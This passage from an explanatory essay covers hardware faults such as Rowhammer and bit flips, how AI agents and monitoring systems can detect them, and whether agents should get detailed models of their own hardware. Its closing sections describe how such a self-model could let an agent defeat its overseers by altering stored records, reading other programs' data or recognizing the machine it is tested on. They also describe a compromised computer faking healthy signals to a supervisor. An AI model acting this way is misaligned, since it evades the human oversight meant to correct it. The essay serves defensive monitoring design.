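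Even when a test result is reported accurately, a pass is only weak evidence that the hardware works. If one GPU in 1,000 is defective and a test misses 60% of defective GPUs, roughly the miss rate of standard stress tests at ByteDance, a pass lowers the probability of a defect only from 0.1% to 0.06%. *BootRIST* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes finding and isolating faulty cores while a computer starts up. This keeps those cores from doing real work, but a core can also develop a fault, or become hot enough to show one, hours later.

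Hardware faults also limit how confident an agent can reasonably be. Suppose it calculates that a plan has a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, but its hardware gets one in ten million such calculations wrong. The chance that the calculation is wrong is then 100,000 times the calculated risk of failure.

An independent machine helps because its errors have different causes, especially if it has a different design and power supply. Physical measurements can also reveal dangerous conditions before any result is wrong. A thermometer near the memory chips would have detected the lamp's heat in the attack on Java before the first bit flipped. However, the reading reaches the agent as bits, which the same possibly faulty processor has to interpret. A switch that cuts the power at a certain temperature avoids this problem because it doesn't need the processor.

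In practice, the regress ends at a component simple enough for people to test thoroughly. Anonymousaisafety sketched such a system for monitoring network traffic. Many computers inspect the traffic, and each reports to a central supervisor through a small separate device that can send only fixed-format messages. If a message had three eight-bit fields, there would be about 16.8 million possible messages, and engineers could test the supervisor on all of them in under five hours at 1,000 a second. People would review each alert before anyone acted on it.

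Each computer in this design also sends the supervisor a signal 100 times a second, so the supervisor soon detects a crash. The commenter admits that a compromised computer could keep sending the signal while reporting nothing suspicious. A defective core could cause the same failure. To catch this, the supervisor would have to send the computers traffic that should trigger an alert and check that it does.

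### Where the disagreement lies

Much depends on whether engineers can list in advance the ways hardware fails. The history of Rowhammer is discouraging, because Half-Double, RowPress and ColumnDisturb each involved an effect that existing defences had left out. Berger and Naseredini avoid part of the problem by allowing any probability of a bit flip. But their model excludes faults that depend on what happened earlier, including the gradual loss of charge that causes Rowhammer in real chips, though they expect to be able to extend the proof. They also assume that disturbance becomes negligible beyond a few rows, but ColumnDisturb can reach much farther. Researchers could measure progress by calculating what share of later discoveries a given year's fault models cover. If that share rises towards 100% even as AI systems join the search, the case for relying on engineering becomes much stronger.

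People also disagree about whether hardware errors remain independent when a system is optimizing. A company that runs large searches could test this with little extra computation by recalculating a random sample of scores and all the winning scores on different hardware. If one score in a million is wrong overall but one winning score in 100 is wrong, the search is selecting for errors, and they shouldn't be treated as noise. Recalculation would still catch these errors unless the second machine made the same ones.

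The effort a physical model requires depends on its level of detail. Berger and Naseredini's model is small, but engineers have to measure the facts it needs on each device. Keeping rows apart also wastes memory. With a blast radius of three rows, only one row in three can hold protected data, and with a radius of 100, only one in 100 can. Researchers could test whether the effort is worthwhile by injecting faults into the computers of two agents and comparing their losses. One agent would have a physical model, and the other would only repeat important calculations elsewhere.

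The duplication example suggests that repeating calculations would work well against random faults, since the agent needs only rough estimates of how often errors happen and how often they recur. A physical model should matter more when an attacker can run code on the same machine, because the agent then has to know what the attacker can reach.

### Whether designers should want such agents

An agent that understands its hardware could recognize a faulty result, report it and refuse to act on it. Operators might otherwise miss some faults. The agent could also estimate its own reliability more honestly.

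Knowledge of its own hardware could also help an agent defeat the people overseeing it. A detailed self-model would include much of what anonymousaisafety says a Rowhammer attacker has to know. An agent in a data centre may already have permission to run code there for hours. With a good enough self-model, it might be able to change a stored record, read another program's data, or recognize the machine on which people test it.

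Withholding the details would give only partial protection. A model trained on published papers about these attacks already knows the general methods, and researchers have discovered many secret details of memory chips just by timing their own programs. Still, such experiments take time, and operators may notice them.

Designers could instead give the detailed model to a separate monitoring system, which would only flag unreliable results or direct the agent to repeat a calculation elsewhere. The agent would get most of the benefit for everyday work, but it couldn't diagnose new faults itself, and the monitor would become a target for attack. A detailed self-model makes an agent safer if its goals match the designers' and more dangerous if they don't. Since designers can't yet reliably verify an advanced AI's goals, they have good reason to start with the separate monitor.
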